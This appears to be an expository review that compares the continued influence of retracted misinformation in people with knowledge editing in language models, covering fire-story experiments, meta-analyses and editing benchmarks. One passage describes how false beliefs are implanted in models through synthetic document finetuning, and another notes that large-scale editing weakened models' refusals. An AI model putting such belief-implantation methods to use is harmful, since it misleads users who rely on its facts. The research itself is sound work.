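# Whether corrected falsehoods keep shaping the reasoning of language models

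## What it means for a corrected falsehood to keep its influence

In the psychology of memory, the continued influence effect is the finding that information people have read keeps shaping their inferences after they read a retraction, a message that the information was false or unfounded. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, note that this happens even in people who demonstrably remember the retraction. Researchers who change facts in large language models have reported something similar. A model gives the new fact when asked for it, then answers a related question as though the old one were still true.

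For example, a person reads a news story about a warehouse fire in which an early message says that a closet held oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one says that it never did. When an experimenter asks why the fire spread so quickly, the reader still blames the gas cylinders. In a similar case, engineers alter a language model so that it names London instead of Paris as the capital of France. When someone asks which river runs through the French capital, the model still answers the Seine.

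The reader and the model can each state the new information, but neither has applied it. Detecting this gap takes two kinds of question. A direct question asks for the changed fact itself (what is the capital of France?). A downstream question asks for something else that depends on the changed fact (which river runs through the capital?). The reader received a true correction, whereas the model received a false one. Much of the research on models also uses false corrections, which affects what the results can show.

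### How a model comes to hold a fact, and how people change it

A language model is a network of numerical weights that predicts what comes next in a text. Training adjusts the weights on an enormous body of text until the predictions are good. Nobody enters facts one by one, but a network that predicts well will complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and in that sense it holds the fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced the recall of such facts largely to the network's middle layers, at the point where it processes the end of the subject's name.

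Researchers write a fact of this kind as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (France, capital, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. The model's answer before the edit is the old fact and the answer the edit produces is the new fact, and either may be the true one. The notation is a simplification. Meng and colleagues point out that the associations run in one direction, so changing a model's answer about the Space Needle does not change its answer about Seattle's landmark, and changing both takes two edits.

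Changing one fact can also change others. If a footballer moves to a new team, his league and perhaps his country of residence change too. Knowledge editing, which changes one fact in a model without retraining the whole model, would ideally make these further changes as well. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) named them the ripple effect of an edit.

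Locate-and-edit methods find the weights thought to store a fact and change only those. Three of them recur throughout the literature:

- ROME, from Meng and colleagues, rewrites a single fact in a single layer.
- MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands of facts at once by spreading the change over several layers.
- AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restricts each change so that, in theory, it leaves the facts the editors want to preserve unaffected.

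Ordinary fine-tuning, a cruder method, continues training the model on the new statement until the model produces it. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned only one layer of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Afterwards the model produced the new fact every time, but it got nearly nine in ten questions about neighboring subjects wrong.

Synthetic document finetuning also continues the training, but on a large set of generated documents that treat the chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim holds. A language model then writes news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that belong to that world. The researchers mixed 40,000 such documents with as many ordinary web pages and put a masked tag at the head of each document, because otherwise the trained model tended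 to bring up the claim in answer to unrelated questions. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) observe in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that every new set of facts needs a new training run, and that the run can degrade the model in ways unrelated to those facts.

In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Cohen and colleagues did this with a sentence beginning "Imagine that". Because the old fact is still in the weights, the only open question is whether it affects the answer. The model may also treat the new fact as a premise it has been given. When Sutradhar and Roger put false facts in the prompt of an otherwise unmodified model, the model sometimes went along with them but almost always cited the prompt as its source.

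### Three outcomes under one name

A model that answers the direct question correctly can fail the downstream one in quite different ways. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) gives examples from an update that changed a date in the history of DNA from 1953 to 1955. In some failures, the model still gave 1953 or gave both years. Other failures had nothing to do with the old date, such as errors about cell structure or an inability to explain DNA replication step by step.

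The plainest case is a model returning to the old fact. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Llama 3 model edited to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States. The model named Trump when the prompt was just the start of a sentence stating who the president is, but went back to Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first. The researchers call this superficial editing. In one of their tests, models edited with AlphaEdit reverted in more than 70 percent of cases, but the researchers had selected these cases because they showed the reversal, so the figure doesn't estimate how often edits fail in general. The prompt also still asks for the edited fact itself, so the experiment shows that the old fact survives, which is necessary for the model to reason from it, but not that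 the model does so.

In other cases the model states the new fact but does not use it, and the downstream answer is just wrong. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of using ROME to make the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, in place of the Burj Khalifa. Asking which country the tallest building is in is then a multi-hop question, one that needs two or more facts chained together, and the answer should change from the United Arab Emirates to France. Across 240 questions built this way, GPT-J gave the edited fact 92.5 percent of the time and the connecting fact (the Eiffel Tower is in France) 90.8 percent of the time. It must therefore have had both facts for at least 83 percent of the questions, but it answered only 28.3 percent of the chained questions correctly.

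In some of the errors, the model gave the new fact, "Eiffel Tower", when the answer should have been a country. The researchers also prompted the model to answer immediately, without a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer), so the result applies only to chaining that a model does without writing it out.

General damage from editing is another separate problem. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, found that AlphaEdit held steady up to 3,000 sequential edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large-scale editing also lowered scores on general language tests and weakened the models' refusal behavior on safety prompts. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that repeated MEMIT edits began to change answers about unedited facts. A model damaged in this way will fail downstream questions and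 many other tasks.

Suppose that after the edit the model answers "London" when asked directly for the capital of France. The Thames then counts as the right answer to the downstream question.

| Question | Sample answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Which river runs through the capital of France? | "The Seine" | The old fact has returned |
| Which river runs through the capital of France? | "The Volga", or only "London" | The new fact is stated but not used |
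| The same question, then: which river runs through Vienna? | "London London London" to both | General competence is damaged |

The last row needs a second question because a single wrong answer could mean either that the model did not use the fact or that the edit damaged it. Vienna's river has nothing to do with the edit, so if the edited model gets the river wrong and the unedited model got it right, that suggests damage.

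Only "the Seine" is continued influence in the strict sense, because it is the only answer whose content comes from the replaced information. This distinction affects how to read published failure rates, since most of the failures counted by Cohen and colleagues' benchmark are not continued influence in this sense. They sorted 200 failed downstream answers for each of six combinations of model and editing method. The model gave the original answer in between 10 and 32 percent of them. In the rest, it either declined to answer, with text such as "unknown", or produced a different error or unrelated text.

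That range may be somewhat low. About half of the benchmark's edits insert recent facts, and *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (2026) leaves that half out of its tests because those edits have no recorded old value that could return. Strict scoring can also miss influence that does not appear in the model's answer. He and colleagues found that after an edit, the original answer was still among the model's ten most likely next words in 46 percent of cases. An old answer ranked that high could plausibly affect the new one without appearing in it, though the ranking alone does not prove that it does.

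### Edits that run from true to false

In the warehouse story, the old information is false and the retraction is true. Many editing benchmarks reverse this. CounterFact, the dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, tests whether an editor can replace correct facts with false ones. In the benchmark from Cohen and colleagues, two of the three sets of edits attach a wrong object to a real subject, as in their example (France, capital, London). The third set consists of real recent facts. Meng and colleagues also used the older zsRE dataset to test whether MEMIT could add correct information.

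Falsehoods are useful for testing editing methods because a model may already give some probability to a true update, in which case an apparent success is weak evidence that the editing method works. A false statement that the model rates as very unlikely makes a harder test, and Meng and colleagues chose theirs for this reason.

For this question, though, the choice reverses the meaning of the result, because a model that answers "the Seine" has gone back to the truth. Countless training documents support the old fact, and it agrees with everything else the model has learned about Paris, London and France. A failure to reason from the new fact may therefore reflect this accurate knowledge and provide little evidence about whether a falsehood persists after correction.

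The right downstream answer is not always clear. If London is the capital of France, either the city or the border could have moved. Slocum and colleagues raise the same difficulty about an implanted claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The year on Earth might then have a different length, or some mechanism might preserve it. They describe the imagined world at length partly to settle such points before anyone scores an answer, whereas a one-line edit leaves them open.

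### What a fair test needs

If a model still gives the old capital when asked for it, the edit has failed, so a test of continued influence has to begin with the direct question. Cohen and colleagues therefore scored only successful edits. They also used only test questions that relied on facts the model could supply before the edit.

The next step is to ask a downstream question that the model could answer if it used the new fact. For example, *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) pairs the question of who the prime minister is with the question of which party the prime minister belongs to. The downstream question can also be much further removed from the new fact. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that bakers commonly bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the usual figure is 350, and then asked for smart-oven code, safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and an estimate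 of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget.

Downstream questions can make an edit look less or more successful than it was. Some depend on a connecting fact that the model never knew, as *ChainEdit* (2025) points out about the benchmark from Cohen and colleagues, and a wrong answer to one of those is no evidence about the edit. Others can be answered by copying from the edited statement, which contains 31.9 percent of the downstream answers word for word in the test set that *PropMEND* (2025) examines.

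The last requirement is a matched control, which is a group or a model that receives identical treatment except that it is not exposed to the falsehood. Experiments on people can include readers whose version of the story never mentions the paint and cylinders, because some people will guess that flammable liquids were involved in any warehouse fire. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues found that an unedited model already favored many of their false claims about events after its training data ended, because the true events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, were surprising enough that the false versions seemed more likely.

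An unedited model is a useful baseline, but it doesn't account for the effects of the extra training itself. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained one copy of a model on false capitals and another on true ones, with everything else the same. The copy trained on false capitals scored 4.39 points lower than the original model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but only 0.31 points lower than the copy trained on true capitals, a difference well within chance. Someone who compared it only with the original model would have blamed the falsehoods for a loss that almost any further training of that kind would have caused.

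Most benchmark edits can't have a control of this kind, because every usable model has already been trained on text that gives Paris as the capital of France. Researchers have to train a model on a falsehood and then correct it, while training a twin model on true statements instead and giving it the same correction. Tian and Rizoiu did this with their capitals. Like the warehouse reader, their model was given a false statement and then a true correction, and it can be compared with a twin that was never trained on the falsehood.

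## Experiments on people who read a retraction

Experiments on people can include the matched control that most tests of edited models lack. The warehouse fire is fictional, so readers have no earlier beliefs about it, and the experimenter decides who reads the false claim. The story comes from Wilkes and Leatherbarrow (1988). Johnson and Seifert reworked it for five experiments in 1994, and many later studies of the continued influence effect use some version of their design.

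### The fire story, message by message

People read 15 short messages, one at a time, and cannot go back. The messages open with the first report of the fire, and readers learn that it may have started with a short circuit in the wiring of a closet. In message 6, a police investigator named Lucas passes on reports that cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders had been in the closet before the fire. After six messages with other details, Lucas reports in message 13 that the closet had actually been empty.

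The control group never reads about the paint or the cylinders. In the French version that Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) used in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, control readers learn in message 6 that the closet was empty, and their message 13 is about two injured firefighters who have left the hospital. The other 13 messages are identical, and both groups finish the story with the same true information about the closet.

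Immediately afterwards, Connor Desai and Reimers asked six inference questions, then six factual questions, then two about the retraction. Because the retraction questions came last, they couldn't remind people of the retraction while they were answering the others. The inference questions, such as "What was a possible cause of the fumes?", are the downstream questions in this design. The factual questions, such as what business the firm was in, check how well people remember the story. One of the retraction questions asks what the point of Lucas's second message was.

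Connor Desai and Reimers counted a typed answer only if it stated or strongly implied that the paint or the cylinders had contributed to the fire. Blaming a gas cylinder explosion counted, while blaming "a lot of flammable things in the shop" did not.

Typing answers puts some people off and scoring them takes time, so they also wrote a version with fixed options, in which the reader divides ten points among four explanations for each inference question. For the question about what caused the explosions, the options are the gas cylinders, steel drums of liquid accelerant, chemicals in the photocopiers, and cooking equipment, which doesn't fit the story. Over six questions, a reader can give the false claim from 0 to 60 points.

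### The original result and a replication in French

In Johnson and Seifert's Experiment 1A, American psychology students read the messages from booklets in group sessions, at their own pace. Students who had read the claim and its retraction remembered the story about as well as the control group, but they referred to the paint and cylinders more often when they explained the fire. Laurent and colleagues report the difference in these references as d = 1.521. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.52 puts the average student who read the retraction above about 94 percent of the control group, a very large effect by the standards of psychology.

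The students had not simply missed the retraction. Connor Desai and Reimers write that in a related experiment by Johnson and Seifert, 95 percent of those who read a plain retraction could report it when asked.

Nearly thirty years later, Laurent and colleagues found no successful direct replication of Experiment 1A, so they attempted one. They translated the original text into French, put it online and used the fixed-option questions. They excluded eight of the 52 participants because their points did not add up to ten, which left 21 who had read the claim and its retraction and 23 controls. The corrected readers gave the false claim an average of 21.7 points out of 60, and the controls gave it 15.8. The spread within the groups was about 8.55 points, so d = (21.7 − 15.8) / 8.55, or about 0.69. Recall was almost the same in the two groups, at 5.3 and 5.2 out of 8.

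Someone who had no idea what caused the fire and split the points evenly among the four options would give the false claim 15 points. The control group, who had never heard of the paint, gave it 15.8. So only the extra six points or so that the other group gave it can come from what that group read.

The replication confirms the direction of the original result but gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size. The 95 percent confidence interval for d runs from 0.08, which is almost no effect, to 1.29, which is nearly as large as the original. Laurent and colleagues planned for a very large effect, which eight readers per group would have been enough to detect. They state that their final sample could reliably detect effects as small as d = 0.397, but this looks like a mistake, because the usual calculation for groups of 21 and 23 gives about 0.87. When a study this small finds a significant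 difference, it is more likely to overestimate the difference than to underestimate it.

Only two of the eight recall questions concerned the messages that differed between the groups, and the paper compares total scores. It therefore shows that the claim influenced people who had read a retraction, but not that it influenced those who remembered the retraction.

### Readers who met the paint only in the retraction

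In message 13, Lucas says that the closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" was empty. The corrected readers in the French study therefore read about the paint and cylinders twice, while the controls never read about them. The extra six points could come from readers having taken the claim as true for a while, or from their having those objects in mind when asked about explosions, whatever they believe about them.

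Connor Desai and Reimers separated these possibilities with a different control group. For these readers, message 6 was advice to local residents to keep their windows and doors shut. They first read about the paint and cylinders in message 13, in the sentence that denied either had been there. If the effect depends on building an explanation of the fire around the claim, these readers should have mentioned the paint less often than readers who had believed in it for seven messages.

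In the experiment with typed answers, which had 157 participants, people referred to the paint and cylinders about equally often whether they had read the false claim alone, the claim and its retraction, or the retraction alone. In the experiment with fixed options, which had 166 participants, both groups that read the retraction gave the false claim fewer points than the group that read only the claim, and those two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

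Connor Desai and Reimers concluded that a claim continues to influence people as much when they read it only in its retraction as when they first read it as fact. Laurent and colleagues objected that people may mention flammable liquids unprompted, and that a perfectly effective retraction would also produce equal scores. The French control group supports their objection for the fixed options, because readers who had never seen the false claim still gave it points.

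The objection has less force against the typed answers. Under the strict scoring, few people would mention paint or gas cylinders in a closet without having read about them, so Connor Desai and Reimers saw little use in a control group that never read about them. But in that experiment, the retraction made no detectable difference even compared with no retraction. Either it had no effect, or the scores were too noisy to show one. If they were too noisy, they also could not have shown a difference between the two groups that read the retraction.

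The fixed-option experiment is therefore the more informative of the two. With 56 readers in each group that read the retraction, it would very probably have detected a difference as large as the French study's 0.69, but it could easily have missed one of 0.2. So having first read the claim as fact may have some effect beyond that of merely reading about it, but probably a smaller one than the French result would suggest if belief in the claim fully explained that result.

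Laurent and colleagues also suggest that the outcomes differed because Connor Desai and Reimers kept each message on the screen for at least ten seconds, which may have made people think harder about the retraction. That is possible, but the two studies also compared corrected readers with different groups, and this alone could explain the disagreement.

| What the comparison group reads | What the difference from corrected readers measures |
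|---|---|
| The claim, with no retraction | How much the retraction reduced the claim's influence |
| Nothing about paint or cylinders | What remains after reading the claim and the retraction |
| Paint and cylinders only in the retraction | What reading the claim as fact adds to reading about it at all |

Even the simplest comparison, between readers who got a plain retraction and readers who got none, gave inconsistent results across Connor Desai and Reimers's four experiments. In an early pair with 21 to 33 readers per group, a plain retraction significantly reduced references to the paint in the typed answers but not in the fixed-option ones. When they repeated both experiments with larger groups, the reduction was significant in the fixed-option answers but not in the typed ones. They suspect that a plain retraction has a small effect on typed answers to this story, and that the sample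 sizes common in the field are too small to detect it consistently.

### Two averages that are far apart

Two meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies, found that misinformation persists after correction, but their estimates of how much remains differ by a factor of seven or more.

Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. They found that correction does not entirely remove the effect of misinformation, with an average of r = −.05. Here r is a correlation, and the minus sign marks how far the correction falls short. For two groups of equal size, the conversion to d is

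d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

Ignoring the sign, this gives d = 2 × 0.05 / √(1 − 0.0025), or about 0.10. With a d of 0.10, the average corrected person ranks above 54 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 sets of results from 6,878 people and estimated the persistence of false beliefs after correction at d = 0.75 to 1.06. By that estimate, the average corrected person still believes the falsehood more strongly than 77 to 86 percent of the comparison group.

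Both teams seem to have compared the same groups, so the choice of groups probably doesn't explain their different results. The studies in the 2017 analysis involved people who saw the misinformation, people who saw the misinformation and a correction, and people who saw neither. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2025) defines persistence as the difference between corrected people and people who saw neither message. Walter and Tukachinsky's conclusion that correction leaves some of the effect in place implies the same comparison, since a comparison with people who saw only the misinformation would measure how much the correction helped.

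A better explanation is the size of the initial effect. In the 2017 analysis, misinformation alone had a very large effect (d = 2.41 to 3.08). People who know nothing about an invented event will believe nearly anything a report tells them about it. If persistence is 0.75 to 1.06, roughly a third of the initial effect survived the correction, which is still a large effect. A third of a much weaker initial effect would be near 0.10. A low persistence figure can therefore mean that the corrections worked well, or that the misinformation never convinced many people.

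The "third" is a rough estimate. In the same analysis, corrections reduced the effect by 1.14 to 1.33. Subtracting that from the initial effect leaves at least 1.08, slightly more than the highest figure for persistence. The researchers probably averaged partly different comparisons or standardized the averages differently.

The higher estimate may also be inflated because some studies were never published. Chan and Albarracín report that studies finding little persistence seem to be missing from the published literature on science misinformation, perhaps because researchers who study persistence tend not to publish them. They say they reported the same kind of bias in the earlier analysis.

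The results behind the lower estimate also vary a great deal. A single experiment on 6,527 people that found a correlation of .05 would have a p-value (the probability of a result at least this large if there were no effect) well below .001. Walter and Tukachinsky's p-value is .045, just under the usual threshold of .05, probably because results differ across their 32 studies and the model allows for that. If so, 0.10 is an average over situations in which a lot of the misinformation survived and others in which little or none did, and it would be a poor prediction for any one of them.

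### The dispute over science misinformation

Chan and Albarracín (2023) concluded from a meta-analysis that attempts to debunk false claims about science "were, on average, not successful". Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) replied in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this null result came from combining two different effects in one number.

That number was d = 0.19 in the original analysis of 74 studies and 205 effect sizes, and this figure appears in the preprint of the commentary by Butler and colleagues. Chan and Albarracín then found mistakes in how they had coded some effects. Their corrected analysis of 75 studies and 245 effect sizes gives d = 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Neither figure differs significantly from zero.

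The dispute is over what a debunking effect of zero means. Chan and Albarracín calculated what they called the debunking effect by giving the persistence effect a negative sign and combining it with the correction effect. The correction effect is the difference between people who saw only the misinformation and people who also saw a correction, so it measures how much the correction reduced the misinformation's influence. The persistence effect is the difference between people who saw both and people who saw neither, so it measures the influence that remained after the correction. A debunking effect of zero therefore means that corrections removed about as much of the misinformation's influence as they left behind.

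In *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, Simmons (2025) compares averaging correction and persistence effects to misjudging a diet. If someone wants to lose ten pounds and loses five, averaging the five pounds lost with the five still to lose would wrongly suggest that the diet did nothing. Suppose that made-up evidence raises people's belief that eating ants cures COVID by 40 points on a scale, and a correction then lowers it by 20. The correction effect is +20 and the persistence effect, for the increase that remains, is −20. Their average is zero, even though the correction removed half of the increase.

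Simmons separated the two effects in the corrected data, and Chan and Albarracín gave their own figures for each effect in their response to the post. The estimates differ slightly because the two analyses make different assumptions about effect sizes from the same study. The table also includes the 2017 meta-analysis, which used "debunking" for what the later meta-analysis called the correction effect. The table shows persistence as a positive number throughout.

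| Effect | Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017 | Chan and Albarracín, science claims | Simmons, same science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 1.14 to 1.33 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Persistence | 0.75 to 1.06 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Both combined | not combined | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Both analyses of the science data find that corrections work, but only partly. Chan and Albarracín reply that they never suggested corrections had no effect. They write that their study aimed to find out what makes debunking more or less successful, and that the overall average mattered little for that purpose.

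They defend combining the effects on two main grounds. First, only 28 percent of the experiments measured both correction and persistence, while 45 percent measured only correction and 27 percent only persistence, so separate analyses would each have had fewer data. Second, each set of results showed signs of publication bias. Studies in which corrections failed seemed to be missing from one set, and studies in which misinformation faded seemed to be missing from the other. The combined results looked balanced.

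The argument about bias is reasonable. If one set of results makes corrections look too good and the other makes them look too weak, combining them might cancel some of the error. But the combined number still measures the balance between success and failure, and a more accurate estimate of that balance doesn't show whether corrections help. Chan and Albarracín also point out that they used a multivariate method instead of a simple average, but this made almost no difference. Simmons got 0.110 with their method and 0.114 with a simple average.

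Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main results from the original data and code, but the effect of corrections became statistically significant when they used other meta-analytic methods. They also found weaker signs of publication bias than the original study had reported, which somewhat weakens the case for combining the effects.

The two sides also disagree about how other researchers have understood the result. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52 citing papers, or 35 percent, that used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín reviewed the same 52 and accepted only six. Much of the gap comes from differing definitions. For example, a 2024 paper by Chomanski cites the study to support the view that debunking is ineffective, but Chan and Albarracín did not count it because it referred to the debunking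 effect, not the correction effect. Their table also quotes a 2025 paper by Albarracín and Zhou, which describes the finding as "the effect of the correction, which did not achieve statistical significance". Albarracín is one of the study's own authors, so it is understandable that other readers described the finding the same way.

The relevant figure for the continued influence effect is persistence alone, which is 0.34 in Chan and Albarracín's analysis, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.55. This estimate falls between those of the two general meta-analyses. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, likewise reports that debunking generally reduces misperceptions but does not eliminate them.

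### Remembering a retraction and believing it

The fire experiments assign readers to groups at random, so if corrected readers blame the gas cylinders more often than readers who never heard of them, something in the messages caused the difference. It is harder to establish that the corrected readers knew the claim was false and reasoned from it anyway.

Some people who read a retraction may not have known that the original claim was false. In the fixed-option version, Connor Desai and Reimers asked directly what had been in the closet before the fire. In their first experiment of this kind, only 23 percent of people who read a plain retraction correctly answered that the closet was empty. Among people who read no retraction, 86 percent correctly chose the paint and cylinders. By the standard for edited models, which have to pass the direct question first, most people who read the retraction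 had not taken it in. Their answers to the inference questions are therefore little evidence of whether people reason from claims they know to be false.

The direct question may be too strict a test, since paint and gas cylinders are easier to remember than an empty closet. But even on the open question about the retraction, only a little over half of the participants across the four experiments reported it correctly, far fewer than in Johnson and Seifert's laboratory. Connor Desai and Reimers think many of the others remembered the retraction but did not realize the question was about it. In unpublished work, they found people were much more likely to mention the message when it was labeled "Correction:".

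A stricter analysis would include only the people who can report the retraction and check whether they still blame the cylinders. But people who remember a retraction may also be more attentive or better readers than people who don't, so selecting participants by what they remember means the comparison with the control group is no longer fully random.

The fixed options are also a problem because, for someone who has read only a plain retraction, the gas cylinders are the only listed explanation that the story mentioned. Connor Desai and Reimers acknowledge that some people may have thought the task was to pick the option they had seen before. That would raise the score for the false claim without any reasoning about the fire.

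Even a reader who remembers the retraction might not believe it. Lucas first passes on reports of gas cylinders and later reports that the closet was empty, without explaining the mistake. The questions are about explosions and fumes, which gas cylinders and paint would explain but an empty closet would not. People were also told to use what they knew about industrial fires in general. A careful reader could weigh the conflicting reports, decide that the first was probably right, and blame the cylinders for that reason. Comparison with the control group cannot rule this out, because that group never received conflicting reports. Ruling it out would require asking readers, after the inference questions, whether they believed the retraction.

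## Benchmarks that test what follows from an edited fact

Many experiments on people reuse the same fictional story about a fire, while benchmarks for edited models cover thousands of facts. But most of these benchmarks count only right answers, so an answer based on the old fact lowers the score only as much as any other wrong answer.

Later studies reuse the questions and copy the design of two benchmarks from 2023. The original scores are out of date because the models tested are now several generations old.

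### Six kinds of ripple effect

Cohen and colleagues, who introduced the term ripple effect, built a benchmark called RippleEdits. They describe it as having 5,000 edits, but their breakdown lists 4,000. These are 2,000 recent facts from Wikidata, a public database, and 2,000 false facts, half of them about the subjects of heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. The edits average about 19 to 27 test questions each, for nearly 100,000 in all.

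The questions fall under six criteria. Cohen and colleagues illustrate them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Yes, because being siblings works in both directions |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Yes |
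| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes, because Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes, because this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | No, it is still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

Either answer is defensible in the last row. Cohen and colleagues treat Prince's mother as unaffected by the edit, but their description of how they generated the questions includes a rule that siblings have the same mother. By that rule, Prince's mother should now be Carminowe's.

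Only the first three criteria use downstream questions. Subject aliasing repeats the direct question with another name for the subject, and the last two check that the edit left other facts unchanged. The average over all six therefore hides large differences between criteria. Methods that change the weights averaged between 38 and 66 percent, but every method scored at least 86.8 percent on aliasing. Cohen and colleagues also give separate scores for GPT-2 edited with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to work out the weight changes. These methods scored between 14 and 39 percent on the three downstream criteria.

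When ROME edited GPT-J, accuracy on one type of question, logical generalization, was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that more facts depend on a popular subject, so an edit has to change more of them. Training text also repeats the old facts about popular subjects more often, so the model could also be falling back on those facts. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

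In-context editing did best. On the false facts about randomly chosen subjects, it scored 82.5 percent with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, compared with 48.7 percent for ROME. Its lead on that model averaged 29 points across the three sets of edits.

In the error analysis, the two larger models also returned to the old fact less often with in-context editing than with ROME. The old answer made up 20.5 percent of ROME's failures on LLaMA and 24 percent on GPT-NeoX, compared with 11 and 10 percent of the failures with in-context editing. Most of the in-context editing failures were non-answers. If the LLaMA figures are typical, roughly 10 percent of all ROME answers were the old one, compared with about 2 percent for in-context editing. GPT-2, the smallest of the three models, showed no such advantage (27 percent of failures for ROME and 32 percent for in-context editing).

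These percentages probably understate how often edited models gave the old answer when it should have changed. About a quarter of the benchmark's questions test preservation or relation specificity. The old answer is correct on those questions, so a wrong answer there cannot count as a return to the old one. If a quarter of the sampled failures came from these questions, excluding them would raise ROME's figure from 20.5 percent to about 27 percent.

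### Questions that chain several facts

In *MQUAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) focused on multi-hop questions. They began with chains of two to four true facts from Wikidata. In one chain, Andrew Stanton created WALL-E, Stanton works for Pixar, and Pixar has its headquarters in Emeryville. They discarded any chain that contained a fact GPT-J could not recall.

ChatGPT then wrote three versions of a question that spans the chain, such as "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" The researchers replaced at least one fact in the chain with a false one. In this example, James Watt becomes the creator of WALL-E, and the University of Glasgow's headquarters moves to Beijing. The university did employ Watt, so that fact needs no edit. The right answer changes from Emeryville to Beijing. The model gets credit if it answers any of the three versions correctly.

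The table gives the results for GPT-J, in percent. The unedited model's score is for the original answers, and the other scores are for the new ones.

| Method | Recalls every fact in the chain | Answers the multi-hop question | Answers it with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
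| MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After a MEMIT edit, the model had all the facts it needed for nine in ten questions, but it answered only 7 percent of them correctly. Having the model write out its steps helped most with ROME, where it more than doubled the score.

A second set, of 1,868 questions, uses real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as Rishi Sunak replacing Boris Johnson as British prime minister. One question asks who is married to the prime minister. Without a chain of thought, GPT-J answered 34.3 percent of these questions correctly before editing, 0.3 percent after editing with ROME or MEMIT, and 16 percent after editing with MEND. With a chain of thought, it answered 46.8 percent correctly before editing and 38.2 percent after editing with MEND.

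Scores fell further when Zhong and colleagues inserted the edits for many questions at once. MEMIT's score with a chain of thought dropped from 11.8 percent with the edits for one question at a time to 5.4 percent with the edits for 3,000 questions. On the real changes, MEND dropped from 38.2 to 4.6 percent. Damage to the weights can't fully explain the drop, because scores also fell for a system that leaves the weights alone and looks up each edit in a list. As the list grew, that system's score with GPT-J on the false edits fell from 38.9 to 14.2 percent.

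Large batches also exposed a fault in the benchmark, because an edit for one question can contradict a fact that another question needs. For example, if one edit places the University of Glasgow in Beijing, the listed answer to another question that relies on its being in Glasgow is no longer correct. Zhong and colleagues corrected their test set of 3,000 questions in September 2024, after Henry Zhong of Rice University pointed out a problem, and they recommend that researchers use the corrected version. In earlier tests with large batches, some right answers may have been marked wrong.

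### How much of the failure comes from editing

Before any editing, GPT-J could recall every fact in every chain but correctly answered only 40.5 percent of the questions, even with three versions of each to try. A wrong answer after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the old fact still influences the model's reasoning, because the model may just be bad at combining facts.

After a ROME edit, the model recalled every fact in 84.6 percent of the chains. If it had combined those facts as successfully as the unedited model did, it would have scored 0.846 × 40.5, or about 34 percent. It scored 7.4 percent, so the edit seems to have lowered the score by about 27 points beyond the loss from facts the model failed to recall.

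That figure is probably too high, because an unedited model doesn't always need to combine facts. News articles describe Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife, so a model trained on them can learn that answer as a single fact. But no article says that the employer of WALL-E's creator is in Beijing, so the edited model can reach that answer only by combining facts. The chain-of-thought scores fit this explanation, since writing out the steps didn't help the unedited GPT-J but helped considerably after ROME. A better baseline would be how well the unedited model combines facts that never appear together in its training text, but MQuAKE doesn't measure that.

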